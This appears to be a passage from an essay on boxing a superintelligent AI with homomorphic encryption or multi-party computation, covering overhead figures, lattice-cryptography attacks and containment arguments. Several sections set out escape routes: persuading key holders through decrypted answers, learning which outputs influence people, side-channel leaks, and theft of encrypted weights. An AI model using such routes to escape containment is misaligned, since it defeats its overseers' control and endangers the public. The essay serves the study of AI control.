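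To think at any length, a boxed language model would have to choose a token, feed it back in and repeat. In most encrypted systems the user would decrypt each token and send it back, but in a box the key holder would then have to decrypt every step of the AI's reasoning. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that runs the whole loop under encryption. The system ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, on H100s. Reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each further token took 544 seconds, so a reply of 100 tokens would take about 16 hours. The polynomial approximations also changed some of the tokens the model chose.

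Unencrypted, GPT-2 small produces a token in roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds on a modern chip, so encryption would make it roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times slower. For Llama-3-8B, the same work projects 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per generated token.

### Is the overhead between a thousand and a million?

One estimate is that boxing an AI with FHE adds overhead by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The measurements above all fall within that range, although they come from systems with readable weights. Two of the arguments behind the estimate are much weaker.

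One is that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds. In tests by Benaissa and colleagues, an ordinary cloud server squared a batch of 256 encrypted numbers in 8.5 milliseconds, about a thousandth of that time. Their numbers were approximate and had fewer digits, and an exact 32-bit product would take longer. But neural networks tolerate small errors, so the approximate figure is the relevant one. Bootstrapping the result on an H100 would add about 19 milliseconds for a ciphertext that can hold 32,768 numbers.

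The other is a formula in which the computation required doubles with every additional multiplication in a row. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with at least eight multiplications in a row, for more than 250 in total. The formula would then multiply the computation by more than 2²⁵⁰, a 76-digit number, yet the model runs in a minute and a half.

The formula probably describes early schemes without bootstrapping. If every multiplication multiplies noise by noise, the number of digits in the noise doubles each time, and the ciphertexts have to grow to match. CKKS scales the ciphertext down after each multiplication, so ciphertext size grows only in proportion to the depth. Bootstrapping removes even that growth by letting the computation continue indefinitely with ciphertexts of the same size. A network with twice as many layers then takes about twice as long to run. Time was also roughly proportional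 to the number of bootstraps in the GPT-2 experiment, where reducing them from 11,751 to 1,072 per token (a factor of 11) reduced the time from 4,715 seconds to 544 (a factor of about 9).

### Training

All of these figures are for running a trained network. Nobody appears to have trained a large language model under FHE, and doing so under Trask's design would take an especially large amount of computation because the weights would stay encrypted throughout and need repeated bootstrapping. The tutorial avoided bootstrapping only because its code left out the noise.

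Fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained network, needs far fewer steps. A company can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, which would take much less computation to encrypt. Encrypting only the extra weights might protect the private data used for fine-tuning, but it would not box the AI, because anyone with access to the computer could run the original network unencrypted.

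Even if engineers got the overhead of training down to 1,000, the bottom of the estimated range, a training run that normally takes one month would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years, on the same hardware. Finishing it in one year would take about 83 times as many chips. At the overhead of 12,000 that Jayashankar and colleagues' system has for reading a prompt, the same run would take 1,000 years.

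## Would encryption contain a superintelligence? The arguments from 2017 to 2026

If the overhead fell far enough, someone could train a superintelligence under encryption. According to Trask, it could become arbitrarily smart, but without the secret key "all it can do is predict jibberish". This describes how its predictions would look to an outsider. Critics have mostly asked what the AI could do once a key holder starts decrypting them.

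### What encryption blocks

Trask remarked that the AI would find the outside world encrypted too. At least one reader in 2017 found this appealing and argued that an AI unable to read its sensors could not tell whether an action would serve its goals. But Trask's design leaves the network's inputs readable, and encryption does not change what the network can learn from them. If the data describes people, computers and the network's own situation, the network can learn about all of them. Developers who want to keep it ignorant of these subjects have to leave them out of the data, which they can do without encryption.

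Encryption restricts what the network can do to the computer it runs on. A hostile input can sometimes take over an ordinary machine by including text that some program mistakes for a command. Under homomorphic encryption, the machine performs the same additions and multiplications in the same order whatever the hidden numbers are. Even if the AI wrote a perfect computer virus, the machine would only store it as random-looking numbers. As long as the encryption is sound and the key is elsewhere, the AI can affect the world only through the answers that the key holder decrypts. This is the main argument for the method. The *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 survey, mentioned Trask's tutorial favourably.

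Another reader suggested that encryption could at least stop bad actors from altering an AI before it became powerful. Encryption stops them from reading the weights, but in Trask's design anyone with the public key can train the network further, so a saboteur could train it on harmful data without reading them.

### Reading the answers

The main objection in 2017 was that a superintelligence could use its decrypted answers to persuade people to release it, or escape by a less direct route that nobody had foreseen. The critic who raised it thought an AI with very poor social skills might stay trapped, but added that somebody might be foolish enough to hand over the key without being asked.

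Encryption protects people only until the key holder decrypts an answer, and a decrypted answer can do harm without persuading anyone of anything unusual. Suppose the key holder asks for a cancer drug and decrypts a chemical formula. If the drug causes damage that appears only ten years later, ordinary trials could miss it, and people would cause the harm themselves by following the answer.

A second critic pointed out that the usual worry about AI is that it will pursue something other than what people want. Encrypted training follows the same steps as unencrypted training, so it should produce a network with the same goals. Encryption may also make bad goals harder to notice, because developers would have to decrypt the weights and outputs they normally study during training.

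The key holder can reduce the risk by decrypting less, but then the AI is less useful. A student who has been designing a cryptographic box since 2023 considered how much output would be safe. At eight bits per character, 65,536 bits is 8,192 characters, which the student thought was more than enough to persuade someone to release the AI. Even 256 bits (32 characters), closely examined by people outside the box, would probably be too many. By comparison, the Arecibo message, a simple picture that astronomers broadcast into space in 1974, took 1,679 bits.

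Yet a 256-bit answer can be valuable. Aspirin takes 24 characters, or 192 bits, in a standard chemical notation, so a limit strict enough to satisfy the student would also rule out many answers of the kind Trask wanted. The limit would also have to apply to the total output, because a thousand 256-bit answers add up to nearly four times the 65,536 bits the student had already rejected. And if the key holder chooses new questions or training data in response to earlier answers, the network receives feedback and could learn which answers influence people.

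The student concluded that nobody should run a superintelligence to get useful work out of it, even in a box with no output. The box would be a precaution in case someone ran one anyway. This position is consistent, but it abandons Trask's aim of curing cancer and leaves a company no reason to pay for the encryption.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a filter like Christiano's could release only proofs that a computer has checked, and no comparable checker exists for medical or political advice. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released four papers on cryptography whose results came from an internal research version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them. But Lean checks a proof against a formal statement,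 and someone still has to compare that statement with what the paper says. According to Anthropic, only AI models had made that comparison for these papers.

### Have AI systems broken the encryption?

One of the four papers describes a new attack on lattice problems, on which most FHE depends. Earlier, in April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced an efficient quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE). Schneier noted in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that it would break essentially all lattice-based FHE. Eight days after the announcement, Chen acknowledged a bug that he could not fix. According to Ivezic's *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (2026), in August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem related to LWE, and reviewers found two gaps in the proof within days.

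The Anthropic result is different because it concerns Ring-LWE, a structured form of LWE used by CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted neural networks. In ordinary LWE, every coefficient in every equation is a separate random number, which takes up a lot of space. In Ring-LWE, one row of coefficients generates the rest. With four unknowns, the first row might be 3, 1, 4, 2. The next is −2, 3, 1, 4, because each number moves one place to the right and the last returns to the front with its sign changed. Four numbers therefore give the coefficients of four equations, where ordinary LWE would need sixteen. The length of the row is called the degree.

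Anthropic's algorithm exploits this pattern. For a degree n, its running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, whereas cryptographers had expected the time to grow exponentially with n. If an attack took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling the degree from 256 to 512 would increase the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If it took 2ⁿ steps, the same change would increase the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². A larger degree therefore adds much less protection against a quantum computer than people had thought.

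The actual algorithm needs far more steps than this simplified formula gives. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack the weakest settings of two encryption standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

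These estimates are for the NIST standards, which use degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Ryan says that the attack has an advantage only at extremely large degrees. A CKKS ciphertext that holds 32,768 numbers has a degree of 65,536. Two of the standards add more components of degree 256 for higher security, while FHE designers usually raise the degree. The new result is therefore more relevant to FHE than to the standards. The attack is probably still impractical against FHE, because it takes more computation as the degree rises. But FHE also uses much larger numbers than the standards do, so the figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ doesn't apply to it directly.

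Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers and expected the field to switch to ordinary LWE, which was "apparently still standing". For FHE at degree 65,536, losing Ring-LWE's structure would mean storing 65,536 times as many coefficients for the same number of equations.

AI has also led to a slightly faster attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers. It relies on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a note written largely by ChatGPT, Smart (2026) derives one such attack and finds that it would help only with astronomically large problems. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some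 of the cryptography now used on the internet, but that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, hoped that AI attacks would eventually increase confidence in the problems that survive them.

A practical attack would not automatically free a boxed AI. The AI never sees the ciphertexts that represent it, so it would need outside help or a leak in its input data to use the attack. The attack would, however, undermine Christiano's argument about side channels, which assumes that the encryption holds. It would also make theft a bigger problem, because a thief can keep a copy of an encrypted superintelligence until someone improves the attack, and the key holder cannot re-encrypt that copy.

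### Secrecy without the assumption

Christiano later wrote that proving FHE secure without any assumption was far out of reach, and that he hoped aligning AI would be considerably easier. The student's 2023 plan for a cryptographic box tried to avoid any such assumption by using a quantum version of the one-time pad. In a one-time pad, the sender adds a random number to each part of the message and never reuses it. Someone without the random numbers learns nothing, even with unlimited computing power. The physicist Min Liang had proposed a way to compute on messages encrypted this way, with programs running at most three times slower. The student planned to implement it and have a computer verify the proof of its secrecy.

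In 2024 the student found that the scheme leaked information. One of its basic operations flips a target bit only if a control bit is 1. In the encrypted version, the ciphertext changed only when the hidden control bit was 1, so anyone watching could read that bit. The same flaw exposed whole programs. If a hidden program returned to its starting state every three steps, its ciphertext did too. The student repaired some of the operations by changing the keys during the computation, but this did not work for one operation needed to run arbitrary programs.

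In July 2026 the student proposed secure multi-party computation (MPC) as a replacement, using protocols from the 1980s. These protocols represent each secret number as the height of a line at x = 0. To share the number 5, someone picks a random slope, say 2, and gives Alice the line's height at x = 1, which is 7, Bob its height at x = 2, which is 9, and Charlie its height at x = 3, which is 11. A line from any starting height can pass through a single point, so nobody learns anything about the secret alone, but any two of them can draw the line and read off the 5.

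Suppose they also share the number 3 on a line with slope 1, which gives them 4, 5 and 6. To multiply the shared numbers, each party multiplies the two values it holds, which gives 28, 45 and 66. These lie on the curve 15 + 11x + 2x², whose starting height is 15, the correct product. The protocol needs a third party because it takes three points to identify a curve of this kind. The parties then exchange random-looking messages to turn the curve back into a line before the next multiplication.

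The student ran Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can imitate any computer, about three times slower than without the protocol, but all three shares were on one computer, which defeats the purpose of splitting them. For a real box, the student recommended keeping the machines at least a kilometre apart. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the 250 or more successive multiplications in Llama-3-8B would add about a millisecond of travel time. With machines on opposite sides of the Earth, they would add more than ten seconds. The volume of data to send would probably be a larger problem than the distance.

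MPC removes the assumption about lattices, but it requires that no two of the three parties share what they know. The parties also need good random numbers and private channels between them, and they must follow the protocol. A larger group can be set up so that more parties would have to collude to recover anything, such as four out of seven.

MPC also makes side channels important again. In Christiano's box, the machine running the AI can safely leak everything it does. In the three-party box, one machine's radio emissions reveal nothing, but someone who picked up the emissions of two machines could combine them to reconstruct the AI's hidden values. In 1943, a Bell researcher noticed that a machine for encrypting with one-time pads gave off radio pulses that revealed the original message, even though the mathematics of the one-time pad was perfect. The student thought there was about a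 95% chance that a superintelligence would find some flaw, even in a box with a proof of perfect secrecy and the approval of thousands of cryptographers.

### Would anyone use it?

Christiano no longer thinks this kind of boxing addresses the most important danger. In a later comment on a proposed prize for better FHE, he recalled that the 2010 idea had mostly amused him because it used encryption to protect people from the data instead of the other way round. He doubted that side-channel attacks by very sophisticated AIs would be a large part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI widely or use it heavily internally, and thought it could cause plenty of trouble there long before an AI used in an extremely limited way had much effect on the world. Even a tenfold overhead seemed too much to him. He preferred protection against side channels with less overhead, and caution about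 how people use an AI's outputs. Another commenter suggested running tests on isolated computers inside metal enclosures that block radio waves, with one-way data links and a full reset after each test.

His argument about deployment is hard to answer, because a box protects nobody if the owners choose to run their AI outside it. The cost of encryption makes that choice likely. A $100 million training run would cost $1 billion with a tenfold overhead and $100 billion with a thousandfold one. Companies also build advanced AI to sell access to it, and restricting its outputs leaves them less to sell. Trask's other aim, protection from theft, gives them a commercial reason to encrypt their weights. But a company with that motive would hold the key itself and could decrypt every answer, so encryption would protect the weights from thieves without limiting what the AI does.

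Trask described encryption as creating a "valuable power imbalance" between a user and a superintelligence, but it also creates an imbalance between the key holder and everyone else. The key holder can keep the AI's answers secret and decide who benefits from them. Critics have argued that this concentration of power could be about as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if the people in charge mean well.

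One remedy is to divide the key among several people or countries. The miniature key, 3, can be split into 71 for Alice and 32 for Bob if all arithmetic wraps around at 100. To decrypt (18, 5), the earlier encryption of 2, Alice computes 5 × 71 = 355, which wraps to 55, and Bob computes 5 × 32 = 160, which wraps to 60. Adding 18 gives 133, which wraps to 33, and 33/16 rounds to 2. Neither holds the whole key. In a real scheme each also adds a little noise, because otherwise anyone could divide Alice's 355 by 5 to find her share. A group can also split the key so that, say, any five of nine members can decrypt together.

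The common estimate that multi-party methods would make FHE another hundred times slower applies if the parties share the key and also run the AI jointly. If they share only the key, they have to cooperate only to create it and to decrypt answers, so the added slowdown could be small. A persuasive AI would then have to win over five people instead of one. But any five could also agree to use its answers for their own benefit, and dividing the key would not let outsiders check what they decrypt.

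Faster encryption would bring its own dangers. Someone could train a superintelligence on rented cloud computers without the owners seeing what the computers were running, though the overhead currently makes this far too expensive. The student worried about helping people evade regulators in this way, and also about the AI inside the box. If the AI were conscious, a malicious key holder could make it suffer, and the encryption would hide the suffering from everyone else.
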